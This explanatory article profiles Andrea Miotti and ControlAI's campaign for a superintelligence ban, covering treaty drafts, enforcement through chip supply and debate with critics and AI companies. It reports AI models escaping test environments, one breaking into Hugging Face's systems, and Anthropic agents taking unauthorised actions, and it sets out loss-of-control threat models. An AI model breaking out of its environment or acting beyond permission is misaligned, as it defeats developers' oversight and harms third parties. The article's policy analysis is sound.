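# Andrea Miotti: leadership of ControlAI and the public case for banning superintelligence

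## Who is Andrea Miotti, and how did the proposals change from 2023 to 2026?

Andrea Miotti is the chief executive of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns in the UK, the US, Canada and Germany for a law against developing superintelligent AI. Miotti founded the organisation in 2023, while still working at the AI company Conjecture, and has since argued for the ban in op-eds, on television and before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the official biography, ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti*, the organisation wants to prohibit superintelligence because AI experts think it could wipe out humanity.

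Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that outperforms humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Miotti's definition has varied, and the exact wording matters for any law. A treaty he drafted in 2023 covers AI that beats people "in most or all domains", while *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) uses "all cognitive tasks". A system that beat people at nine kinds of work in ten would meet only the first definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, roughly human-level performance over a wide range of tasks.

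Narrow AI does one kind of job, such as reading medical scans or predicting protein shapes, and Miotti does not want to ban it. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human help. Compute is the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Engineers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The totals for large models have 24 or more digits.

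Miotti came to AI from technology policy. The Org's *Andrea Miotti*, a career profile, lists a summer of trade and innovation research at a United Nations agency in 2017, two years as economics and Asia editor at the outlet Election Day, and nine months of technology policy consulting in Brussels. Miotti joined Conjecture in June 2022. By September, as ITIF's *Andrea Miotti* records, Miotti was its head of AI policy and governance and was taking part in a discussion of whether the EU should regulate general-purpose AI. (ITIF is a technology think tank in Washington.)

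Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two of Conjecture's founders, have worked with Miotti on the campaign ever since. They wrote a long statement of the case with Miotti in 2024 and testified together before the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025. Miotti wrote in a forum comment that Leahy has since moved to Washington and leads ControlAI's American work.

According to ControlAI's *About Us*, the group is a private company limited by guarantee in the UK and a 501(c)(4) in the US. The UK form has no shareholders and is often chosen by British non-profits. The US form is tax-exempt and allows lobbying to be the main activity, which suits a group that has drafted bills for both countries. ControlAI used to campaign on more than superintelligence. The notes to a podcast from late 2024, *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti*, list the slogans then on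 its website: control deepfakes, control scaling, control foundation models.

### A ban with one exemption

Every one of Miotti's policy plans from 2023 on contains a ban, though the early proposals centre on an international laboratory and the recent ones on the ban itself. The exemption changed, and with it the conditions for ever lifting the ban.

Miotti first proposed the laboratory in a TIME op-ed, *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, written ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. He called it the Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, and modelled it on CERN, the European physics laboratory. MAGIC would be the only place in the world doing advanced AI research. Under the proposal, it "would be illegal for other entities to independently pursue AGI development". Miotti compared this to the rules on dangerous pathogens, which let a few high-security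 laboratories handle the worst ones while ordinary drug research continues under a regulator.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) worked out the design that October in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse any training run above about 10²⁴ FLOP. They would also keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that did not join. The laboratory would be somewhere neutral, such as Singapore. Its scientists would undergo background checks, sign non-compete clauses and work on machines cut off from the internet. They would first rebuild the abilities of existing models in a form they could prove safe, and only then extend them, slowly. If the proof failed, they would stop and wait. The first products would be narrow scientific tools. If those went well, general-purpose systems would follow.

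Hausenloy and colleagues argued for giving one laboratory a monopoly because they expected the safer designs they had in mind to lose any open race to ordinary "black-box" models, which gain more from extra compute. Banning everyone else would give the safer designs time to work. One of their examples of such a design, "cognitive emulation", was Conjecture's own line of research. They conceded that a single closed site could slow safety research, and suggested a network of up to ten laboratories instead. They expressly left aside whether governments would ever agree to any of this.

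The same month, in *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) put the idea to the governments coming to the summit. Akash Wasil was then also at ControlAI. The two asked for MAGIC, along with a worldwide cap on training compute and a rule they called "gating critical experiments". The cap had three tiers. Below a "danger threshold", nothing would change. Between that and a higher "moratorium threshold", a company would have to show a regulator positive evidence that its system was safe before going ahead, much as the builder of a nuclear plant must. Above the moratorium threshold, only MAGIC could build systems.

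That middle tier was stricter than it sounds, because a regulator who took the rule seriously would have had to turn away every applicant until the science improved. *Taking control* gives sample tests, such as showing that breaking a model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000, or that the system will not deceive people on its own initiative. But it concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety".

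The draft treaty followed in November. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, titles it "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". Wasil's role is a little unclear, because the current copy names only Miotti, while *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, credits both.

Article II of the treaty contains two bans, one based on compute and the other on capability. Under the first, states would prohibit the development, possession and use of any system above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would regulate anything above 10²¹. They would meet in Geneva every year to revise these thresholds, which Miotti expected to fall as better algorithms got more out of the same chips. The second ban covers human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence, civilian or military, however little compute they need. It led directly to the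 present campaign, which is narrower because ControlAI now names only superintelligence.

The size limit was also stricter than Miotti and Wasil's description of it suggests. They called 10²⁴ FLOP "around the size of ChatGPT" and said that nearly all AI work would continue unhindered, which was true by number of projects. But outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 20 times the limit. Because the draft treaty forbids possession and use as well as development, a country that signed it as written would have had to switch GPT-4 off.

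Article VI of the treaty provides for an international agency that would study how to control very powerful AI. The agency could lift the compute limit on "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The 2023 ban was therefore a conditional moratorium with no end date, and the agency's research was meant to meet the condition.

*Taking control* also had a timetable. One major country would impose a national cap and build a "kill switch" for halting training runs or withdrawing models, with regular drills, such as taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Governments would see the treaty six months after the summit, and most of the major AI powers would have signed it six months later, by November 2024. There was no treaty by then.

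### Twenty years without superintelligence

Miotti published two documents in October 2024. He wrote the first, The Compendium, with colleagues including Leahy, Alfour, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi. They presented it as one place to find the main arguments behind their view of the race to AGI and how to avoid catastrophe. It contains no draft law.

The policy is in the second, *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti wrote with co-authors. It starts from the question of how countries acting together could solve the problem for at least twenty years if AI does threaten extinction. The answer has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries pass laws that stop anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. In Phase 1, Stability, they set up international bodies so that rivalry does not weaken those laws. Phase 2, Flourishing, is for the science needed to build "transformative AI" and keep it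 under control.

On the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti said the twenty-year figure was mainly "a forcing function". A fixed period lets people check whether each proposed measure would last that long. The plan puts superintelligence three to fifteen years away, and Miotti thought it mattered little when in that range it arrived, because governments build institutions so slowly.

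Phase 0 forbids superintelligence and several steps toward it, because Miotti thinks each of those steps would defeat any other safeguard.

The most contested rule bans AIs from improving AIs. Miotti and the co-authors coined the term "found systems" to keep the rule from covering ordinary software. The term refers to programs that are produced by mathematical optimisation, as large language models are, and that no person wrote line by line. Under the rule, a found system may not improve another found system. Miotti's clear example of a violation was GPT-4 giving considerable help in building GPT-5. Using AI to design chips or transcribe a meeting of AI developers would stay legal. An engineer who has a chatbot write some of the code for the next model falls between these cases, and Miotti was content to leave that to protocols and the courts.

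Readers of *A Narrow Path* immediately criticized this rule. One thought it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be worth passing. The reply was that the new definition confined the rule to a very small share of AI activity. The reader answered that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI today are found systems. Both have a point. The rule doesn't stop anyone from using ChatGPT to write a letter, so most users would never notice it, but it would restrict the AI companies' own engineers. It would restrict them more now than in 2024, when Miotti could describe companies' use of their models to speed up development as a matter of degree, because that is now the normal way to build models.

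Developers also may not build an AI that can break out of the environment they put it in. Miotti's example was OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a broken challenge during a 2024 security test and solved it by getting into the system that ran the test. Another prohibition covers "unbounded" AIs, meaning systems whose abilities nobody can predict before deployment. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein program, easily meets this rule because it can only produce protein structures. Miotti said a general chatbot could meet it too if its developer could show, for example, that it had learned no chemistry and so could not help anyone make a chemical weapon.

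A licensing system covers what remains, and here Miotti's position had changed since 2023. Compute was now only "one proxy" for a model's capability, because better algorithms, or more computing power used while answering, can make a model stronger without a bigger training run. *A Narrow Path* therefore also has regulators treat any AI that outperforms human remote workers at their own tasks as though it had crossed the compute threshold. The plan also limits the total computing power of each data centre, so that a country preparing to cheat would need years to smuggle in enough chips, giving other countries time to notice.

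The laboratory remains in Phase 1, under the name GUARD (Global Unit for AI Research and Development). It would do the riskiest permitted work under national-security protection and share the results with member countries once it had proved them safe. Miotti presented it largely as a reason for a country such as Nigeria to sign. Under the 2023 treaty, the agency's research could end in the safe construction of superintelligence. In 2024 Miotti described the aim of the final phase as "transformative AI, not super intelligence", so the ban now also covered the laboratory, which had been the only exemption.

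### From a plan to a campaign

ControlAI's next document, the Direct Institutional Plan of March 2025, changed the audience more than the demand. With *Taking control*, ControlAI had addressed heads of government at a summit and hoped for a treaty within a year. Under the new plan, it informs lawmakers and the public directly about the risk of extinction and asks them to act on it. Miotti has since agreed with an old essay's claim that "only a strong public movement driving government regulation" could solve the problem, whereas the MAGIC paper does not depend on such a movement.

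The ban moved into the headline in October 2025, when TIME published Miotti's "We Need a Global Movement to Prohibit Superintelligent AI". The magazine's 24 November issue carried *The AI Ban We Need*. The demand is simpler than in the 2023 op-ed and in one respect milder. It targets superintelligence, whereas the 2023 treaty would also have outlawed AGI and every model above a size that the industry had already passed.

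Miotti's position is now least settled on what should happen after a ban. In 2023 Miotti proposed introducing the laboratory and the prohibition together, with the laboratory as the way out of the prohibition. When asked on a forum what ControlAI would do if it won, Miotti answered that the work would turn to building institutions for a world that still had very powerful AI, and that someone would have to keep updating the ban as technology advanced. Miotti said it was "unclear to us" whether that work would ever include building superintelligence safely, though a ban that held worldwide would have to come first. Miotti also wrote that winding ControlAI down after a win would be "a completely fine outcome".

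## Why does Miotti want superintelligence banned, and could a ban be enforced?

Miotti's argument for a ban has stayed much the same since the TIME article of November 2025. The fullest version is *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), which the magazine Persuasion published in June. Together the two pieces make this case:

1. The leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence.
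2. Their engineers "grow" AI systems from huge amounts of data and do not understand how the results work inside.
3. AI's abilities are improving much faster than research into controlling it, so nobody will know how to control a superintelligence if one arrives soon.
4. A superintelligence outside human control would pursue its own goals, and humanity would die out if those goals were incompatible with human life.
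5. A careful developer cannot prevent this alone, because nothing stops a different company or country from rushing ahead.
6. Governments must therefore forbid superintelligence, at home and by treaty.

In TIME, Miotti listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek as pursuing superintelligence. The Persuasion essay quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing OpenAI as a superintelligence research company "before anything else".

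Miotti claims that developers don't understand their own systems, and he often cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that we understand about 3% of how AI models work. The figure appears as a direct quotation in TIME and as a paraphrase with a "maybe" in Persuasion. It is best read as a rough remark, since nobody can measure what share of a model people understand. Miotti's broader claim doesn't depend on the figure. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, also told Canadian MPs that AI training "works in mysterious ways, even to the developers".

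Miotti's main evidence of rising capability is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws without human direction. Anthropic withheld it from general release in April 2026. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Miotti gives no date or occasion for the remark, so it is hard to tell which systems Rudd meant or how much access the testers had given the model. The model's general hacking ability is better supported, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that it found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in its first weeks. This is strong evidence that AI can hack, but much weaker evidence that an AI would ever turn on people.

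Miotti's argument depends most on the step from "nobody controls it" to "it kills us", but he says little about it. He relies mainly on the authority of Nobel laureates, leading AI scientists and company chief executives who have warned of extinction. MIRI (2026), a research institute that also wants superintelligence stopped, goes further and considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds it with present methods.

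Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a Stanford course on the social and economic impact of AI, disputes this step in a direct reply, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He thinks computers have no goals beyond their instructions, so a superintelligent one would wait for input. His example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told the model to pursue advanced exploits. Once out, the model finished the task and reported its results.

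But the example supports Miotti's case at least as much. The model broke into another company while carrying out an assignment, using a route its developers had not intended. It didn't need a wish of its own to do this, and a far more capable system could do the same with far worse results. Kaplan calls a failure to carry out the user's intentions a bug. Miotti objects that nobody knows how to fix this bug and that companies are building more powerful systems anyway. However, he has only expert opinion, and no demonstration, to support the step from a serious accident to extinction.

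In The Spectator's *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (2026), Miotti compared the British government to officials in February 2020 who watched the number of Covid cases and ignored how fast it was doubling. Many experts, he wrote, expect superintelligence within two to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a forecast in the same range from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who sees a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. The Spectator piece also cites Winston Churchill as an example, because he wrote in 1924 that science was about to produce weapons of terrible power. He is an odd choice, since as prime minister he later approved Britain's programme to build an atomic bomb.

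### What Miotti told the Canadian parliament

Miotti made his case to the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons a month after Leahy and Alfour appeared there. The committee's *Evidence* (2026), the official record, dates the hearing to 26 January, though a later list of Miotti's puts it in March. He asked Canada to publicly recognise superintelligent AI as a national and global security threat, form a coalition of countries to prepare an international prohibition, and ban the development of superintelligent AI in Canada.

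Canada has no leading AI company, so Miotti needed to show that a country like it could matter. In 1957 the Canadian industrialist Cyrus Eaton funded a scientists' conference on nuclear disarmament in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Miotti credits the Pugwash conferences with shaping Mikhail Gorbachev's views on nuclear weapons and so helping to bring about the treaties between the Soviet Union and the US. He also pointed to human reproductive cloning, which Japan and the UK banned after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. Scores of countries followed, and none pursues it today.

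Human cloning is a better precedent for a ban than nuclear weapons, because countries gave it up altogether, but they had little to lose. Nobody had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in human clones, and a country without any had little reason to fear a neighbour that had some. Nuclear weapons did offer a large advantage, and treaties only limited their spread. Five countries had them when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and nine have them now. That may be a decent result for a weapon that people control, but Miotti argues that one uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere would be enough to wipe out humanity. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who supports a ban, credits luck as well as statecraft for the world's survival so far.

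The Pugwash story is also slow. Gorbachev took power 28 years after the first conference, and Miotti thinks there may be two to five.

One MP, Abdelhaq Sari, doubted the comparison on different grounds. Sari said that nuclear weapons and cloning involve activity on some country's territory, while anyone can use software from abroad. Miotti answered that one country's bomb also endangers all the others, and that a few countries that acted first had still got the rest to follow. His answer explains why Canada should care about a laboratory in California, but not how Canada could enforce a ban there.

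Luc Thériault, another MP, asked about the line between specialised AI and the systems Miotti wants to stop. Miotti said he was "not at all recommending banning narrow AI systems". He wanted a clear ban on superintelligence, which he said threatened everyone "for very little upside".

The systems most people use, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neither narrow nor superintelligent. Miotti told the committee that even the developers of such general-purpose systems do not fully know how to control them. For the most powerful of these, he proposed to "flip the burden of proof", so that a company would have to show that its plans were sensible before going ahead, as a bridge builder must. As with the "affirmative safety" rule of 2023, a strict regulator would have to refuse every company for now, so the ban would begin well short of superintelligence.

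### How enforcement would work

Miotti's enforcement plan depends on the large amount of equipment that advanced AI needs. Each member country would first make it a crime under its own laws to develop superintelligence. It would require data centre operators to disclose whether any customer was breaking the law, and could order a centre to shut down.

Other countries could then check, starting with the chips. Miotti points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and that most of the leading designs come from Nvidia in the US. A few governments can therefore find out who is buying in bulk. The data centres draw as much power as small cities and show up on satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists used free images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024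 to 2025. International inspectors would verify that members kept to the agreement. Members could respond to a country that broke it, or refused to join, with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation.

Anthropic wants a verified pause to be possible, but it is much less confident than Miotti that compliance could be checked. It considers training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Miotti is talking about data centres, while Anthropic is talking about the training runs inside them. A large data centre is nearly impossible to hide, but satellite images cannot show what its computers are doing.

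Kaplan makes a cruder version of the same point, that a big data centre might be mining bitcoin or streaming films, and compares Miotti's method to assuming that every speedboat off South America carries drugs. This is a bit unfair, because nobody needs hundreds of thousands of top AI chips to stream films, and sales records would show where those chips went. It would be harder to catch a company that uses its chips to answer customers' questions during the day and to train a forbidden model at night. Inspectors would need to enter the data centre and examine records of what the machines had run, which is much more to ask of the US or China than accepting satellite photography.

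China is the largest gap in the plan. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein agrees with Miotti that any pause requires control of the chip supply chain. But he expects China to stay out, and to use talk of safeguards mainly to narrow the American lead. Miotti replies that no government wants a technology that could overpower its own security forces. This is a good argument for a government that believes the danger is real, but one that thinks it can control superintelligence will want to build it first.

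Withholding chips would hurt China today. Goldstein attributes the American lead in AI mainly to better access to computing power. But he thinks China is determined to close that gap, and every new export control gives it another reason to build its own chips.

A treaty could stop the next big training run, but nobody can recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, once thousands of people have copied them. If companies came close to building superintelligence before a ban took effect, someone might be able to build it from a downloaded model with far fewer chips than the model's original developers had needed.

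Miotti wants to hurry because enforcement will get harder. As algorithms improve and chips get smaller and more efficient, he expects that within a few years building superintelligence might take so little equipment that nobody could monitor it, and that eventually even terrorists might manage it. How soon this happens depends on the rate of improvement, which is uncertain. If the number of chips needed fell tenfold each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips now would need 1,000 in two years, and those would fit in an ordinary building.

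This is a problem for Miotti's timetable, because *A Narrow Path* asks for twenty years without superintelligence and the chip-based monitoring he describes might work for only a few of them. The 2024 plan partly addresses this by banning AIs from improving AIs, which would slow progress in algorithms. But enforcing that ban would mean policing research, which doesn't require a huge facility.

### Definitions, monopolies and lost benefits

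Lawmakers cannot ban superintelligence without defining it, and Miotti has used several definitions. A widely signed statement from October 2025, reproduced in *The perpetual technological cage*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines it differently, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Kaplan objects that no test distinguishes such a system from today's, so the only workable ban would stop all related research and take current frontier models off the market.

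Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, makes the objection more carefully. In Shapira's recorded debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he argued that most legal definitions of superintelligence would forbid a system that he expects by about 2030 and thinks could be safe. He described this system as one that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, speeds up AI research and is a better lawyer and programmer than anyone in the room.

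Max Tegmark, the MIT professor on the other side, replied that a law could list the harms society won't accept and require companies to show that their systems won't cause them, as drug makers have to, without defining superintelligence. Ball answered that aviation regulators ask for positive facts about parts, such as the alloy in a turbine blade, and that nobody has equivalent facts about a system that can do almost anything. He also expected threatened industries to capture such a regulator and add rules against, for example, job losses.

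Tegmark's approach solves the definition problem, and it is close to the reversed burden of proof that Miotti recommended in Canada. But it is a licensing system, and its supporters should admit that it would cover much more than superintelligence.

Ball also fears that a ban would create a monopoly. He argued that researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, and that under a ban only an approved group could do so, "perhaps a global governmental cartel". This describes Miotti's 2023 proposal almost exactly, since MAGIC was to be the only legal laboratory. The objection applies less well to the later plans, in which nobody may build superintelligence, but it would apply again as soon as anyone proposed lifting the ban. Power could also become concentrated without a ban, since a handful of companies are racing now and whichever wins could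 hold a good deal of it.

According to Wiblin, who interviewed him on a podcast, Ball considers some form of superintelligence very likely within 20 years, but holds that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". Miotti told the Canadian committee that with exponential growth a government acts either too early or too late, and that he preferred too early. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone could still react after the first disaster.

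Anthropic is less certain about alignment than about anything else in its forecast. It thinks future models might find solutions that people have not, but also that small faults might compound as models build their successors. In his testimony to the Canadian committee, Adler called the existing plans for control "flimsy and speculative". Miotti sees no technical solution in sight, but his argument doesn't need alignment to be impossible, because a company that had solved it still couldn't stop a rival that hadn't.

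People who hope for a solution can also seek more time through a slowdown instead of a ban. Axios' *First look* (2026) covers a proposal for the US and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade. A slowdown would win support more easily than a ban, but it would need the same inspectors, who would have the harder job of distinguishing permitted progress from forbidden progress.

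A ban could also block useful technology. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), Daniel Castro argues that a ban would halt scientific progress on the basis of speculation, and he prefers audits and the monitoring of incidents. Kaplan mentions vaccines and self-driving cars, and he thinks the cars could prevent most of the million-plus road deaths a year. But he credits the current gains in science to "merely the current early wave of AI systems", which a ban on superintelligence alone would leave in place. The serious loss would be systems like the one Ball describes, which are general enough to transform medicine but close enough to superintelligence that a cautious regulator would forbid them. Miotti overlooks that loss when he claims "very little upside". A delay of some years is still worthwhile if the risk of extinction is anywhere near as high as he believes,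 but if the risk is tiny, a great many people could die because of the delay.

### How long would a ban last?

Supporters of a ban disagree about whether it should ever end. The October 2025 statement would keep the prohibition until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In the Persuasion essay, Miotti calls for a "doctrine of superintelligence prevention" and sets no condition for lifting it. He has acknowledged elsewhere that ControlAI hasn't decided whether anyone should eventually build superintelligence safely.

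Miotti can campaign without settling whether the ban should be permanent, but negotiators would have to settle it to draft a treaty. A country that expects the ban to end will want to keep its researchers and chips ready for that day, and its rivals will notice. A permanent ban would remove that reason to prepare, but governments would have to give up the technology even if scientists later learned how to control it.

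## What does Miotti say about AI company leaders, and is it fair?

A ban would be much easier to pass if the AI companies wanted one, and for a few days in June 2026 they seemed to be moving toward supporting one. Anthropic and then OpenAI wrote that the world should be able to slow AI development, which news outlets reported as a call for a pause. Miotti replied in ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* that neither company had called for one and that both were deliberately sending mixed signals. He was right about the first point, but his claim about their motives is harder to defend.

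### What the companies proposed

In *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June, Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. They warned that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control. They thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", meaning work on the most advanced models. Anthropic would help build ways for companies to check that their rivals had stopped. If those existed, it expected to slow down or pause, provided other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They added that a lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in the lead.

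OpenAI's essay, *Built for broad benefit*, followed on 8 June. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development "when needed" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). The first of their three goals for the company was to build an automated AI researcher. They thought AI systems working alongside OpenAI's staff might be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, and they argued that alignment itself needs this help.

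Neither essay calls for an immediate pause, but much of the press missed that. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as "urging an industrywide pause", and CNN ran Isidore's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (2026) under a headline about a "global freeze". Opponents of a pause made the same mistake. The Internet Governance Project (2026) criticised Anthropic for reviving a 2023 open letter's demand for a pause.

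### The charge against Clark, Amodei and Altman

Miotti thinks the vagueness is a public relations method. A company mentions many risks and many benefits without committing to a position on any of them. It shows concern to worried staff, journalists and politicians, and optimism to investors and enthusiasts, so each audience feels the company is on its side. Meanwhile it keeps working on recursive self-improvement, which Miotti considers the most direct path to superintelligence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has called allowing such self-improvement the "ultimate risk".

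Miotti cites a two-year-old remark against Amodei, who had called pausing AI the "most extreme" version of an "extreme position", and a CNN interview against Clark. He makes a longer case against Altman, who asked Congress for regulation in 2023. By 2025, OpenAI was warning that regulation would weaken America's advantage over China, and that year it also pushed to override state AI laws. Then in spring 2026 it endorsed state legislation in Illinois, including a bill that would largely have shielded it from liability. Throughout this period it was developing a technology that Altman had called "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

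The record on regulation is the best evidence in the essay, because OpenAI took opposite positions on much the same question within a few years, and each position suited the politics of the time. But this doesn't show that OpenAI had a plan, since a company that simply adapted to changing politics would have the same record.

Miotti's argument from Anthropic's origins is weaker. He says it is no surprise that Anthropic uses OpenAI's techniques, since all its co-founders used to work there and Clark built up OpenAI's press and lobbying operation. But people who leave a company to start a rival may well have left because they disliked how it behaved.

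He also reads more into the two essays than they contain. He says OpenAI aims to have AIs "fully automate AI development", but Altman and Pachocki wrote of increasingly automating research under human direction, and called entirely automating everything dangerous. He finds a clear commitment to recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's post, in which Favaro and Clark reported progress toward it but said it was not inevitable. The difference between his account and theirs may be small in practice, since neither company has said at what point it would stop automating.

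In the harshest passage, Miotti compares the companies to the makers of leaded petrol, who he says pioneered plausible deniability in the 1920s, and to the tobacco industry, which he says refined it from the 1950s. He argues that bad lobbyists deny that their product hurts anyone, while good ones appear worried and promise to keep doing the same thing "responsibly".

The comparison with tobacco companies is only partly fair. Tobacco companies hid harm they knew about, whereas AI companies publish a good deal of the evidence against themselves. Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The picture of the worried lobbyist fits better, because it only requires a company to admit the danger and carry on.

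Abeba Birhane, who runs an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, also distrusts Anthropic's warning. In the Irish Examiner's *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'*, Birhane called it "misleading and overly exaggerated". Birhane thinks the company is inflating the danger, while Miotti thinks the danger is real and the company's response is for show.

Miotti was more careful before the Canadian committee, where he declined to speculate about executives' motives. In the June essay he wrote that "the pattern is deliberate", which is a claim about motives. His argument for a ban doesn't need that claim, because he also believes that competition stops any company from slowing down alone. If that's right, sincere and cynical executives would do much the same thing.

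### What Clark said on CNN

The essay's treatment of Clark is its least fair part. The interviewer, Anderson Cooper, brought up films in which machines kill the people who made them, and asked Clark what the risk was. Miotti writes that Clark "sidestepped that very loss-of-control scenario" and talked about trust instead, comparing AI systems to "hundreds or thousands of new colleagues" arriving in a newsroom. Clark did make that comparison, but he ended the same answer by asking how to "maintain control over fleets of scientists" far larger and faster than any before, a line that Isidore also reported. Miotti could fairly have complained that Clark described loss of control in mild, managerial terms.

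Cooper also asked whether the industry should slow or pause. Miotti quotes the opening of Clark's reply, "We're going to keep building it", but leaves out the rest. Clark added that he had a gas pedal and no brake pedal, and that "surely at some point in the future we might want that option". He imagined taking a foot off the gas and using existing scientific advances.

The full answer still isn't a call for a pause, so it supports the title of Miotti's essay. But it weakens his claim about different signals for different audiences, because Clark told CNN's viewers roughly what he had written in the blog post. He used the same image on the BBC's Newsnight, where, MyJoyOnline reported, he added that the world would eventually need new regulations.

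Readers of Miotti's essay pointed out both cuts. One also objected to the phrase "no concrete commitments", because Anthropic had promised to organise discussions with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other companies, and to publish the results. Anyone can check whether the company keeps that commitment. The same reader conceded that it is far weaker than a promise to pause.

Another reader defended the position itself, arguing that someone who expects AI to go well with sensible precautions can want a brake to be one of them and still think that using it today would deprive the world of a great deal. Such a person disagrees with Miotti about the facts, and stating that disagreement softly isn't deception. This defense seems right but incomplete. The same reader allowed that it may already be late, and that the brake might no longer work by the time something goes visibly wrong.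 Anthropic's conditions make this worse, because a company that doubts everyone else will stop can safely promise to stop when they verifiably do.

Miotti has answered other critics on the same forum, including some who accuse ControlAI itself of deception, but his profile listed no reply to these objections in late November.

### Lobbying money

In one of those forum comments, Miotti says that AI companies are "ramping up their lobbying and influence operations immensely". He cites a Bloomberg Government figure that Washington lobbyists received nearly $130 million for work related to AI in 2025, which he describes as a 370% increase since the release of ChatGPT. That implies a starting point of about $28 million. But the total includes AI-related work for all clients, and banks, hospitals and film studios also have interests in AI policy. It is therefore a better measure of how contested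 the subject has become than of how much OpenAI or Anthropic spends.

The other sum, which Miotti credits to CNBC, is more than $125 million raised by a super PAC, a type of American political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Miotti says that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, coordinates it and that it aims to defeat candidates who want AI regulated. He lists OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among its funders. This supports the charge of playing both sides better than anything Clark said on television, since Altman was asking for international coordination in the same year. However, Miotti names Brockman as a donor, not OpenAI itself.

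He also lists Anthropic's growing super PAC contributions, but gives no amount and doesn't say which candidates the money helps. Money for candidates who favour regulation would count against his argument.

### Did the companies change what they do?

Miotti ended the June essay by predicting that Amodei, and possibly Altman, might speak out less against a pause. But he expected that "little will change in terms of actions" and that the companies would go on pursuing superintelligence at full speed.

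The companies' public statements changed more than he expected. Within days, Amodei called for stronger regulation, including government intervention, in an interview with ABC News (Leath, *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*, 2026). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and Pachocki signed, and both their companies endorsed it. By 12 September, Amodei was urging AI companies to slow down (Euronews, *Anthropic CEO calls on AI firms to slow down pace of development*, 2026).

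Some of the companies' actions changed too. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August. The company had also begun to monitor far more of its training, which used about a fifth as much computing power as the training itself. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks after its agents took unauthorised actions, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the training had resumed by 1 September.

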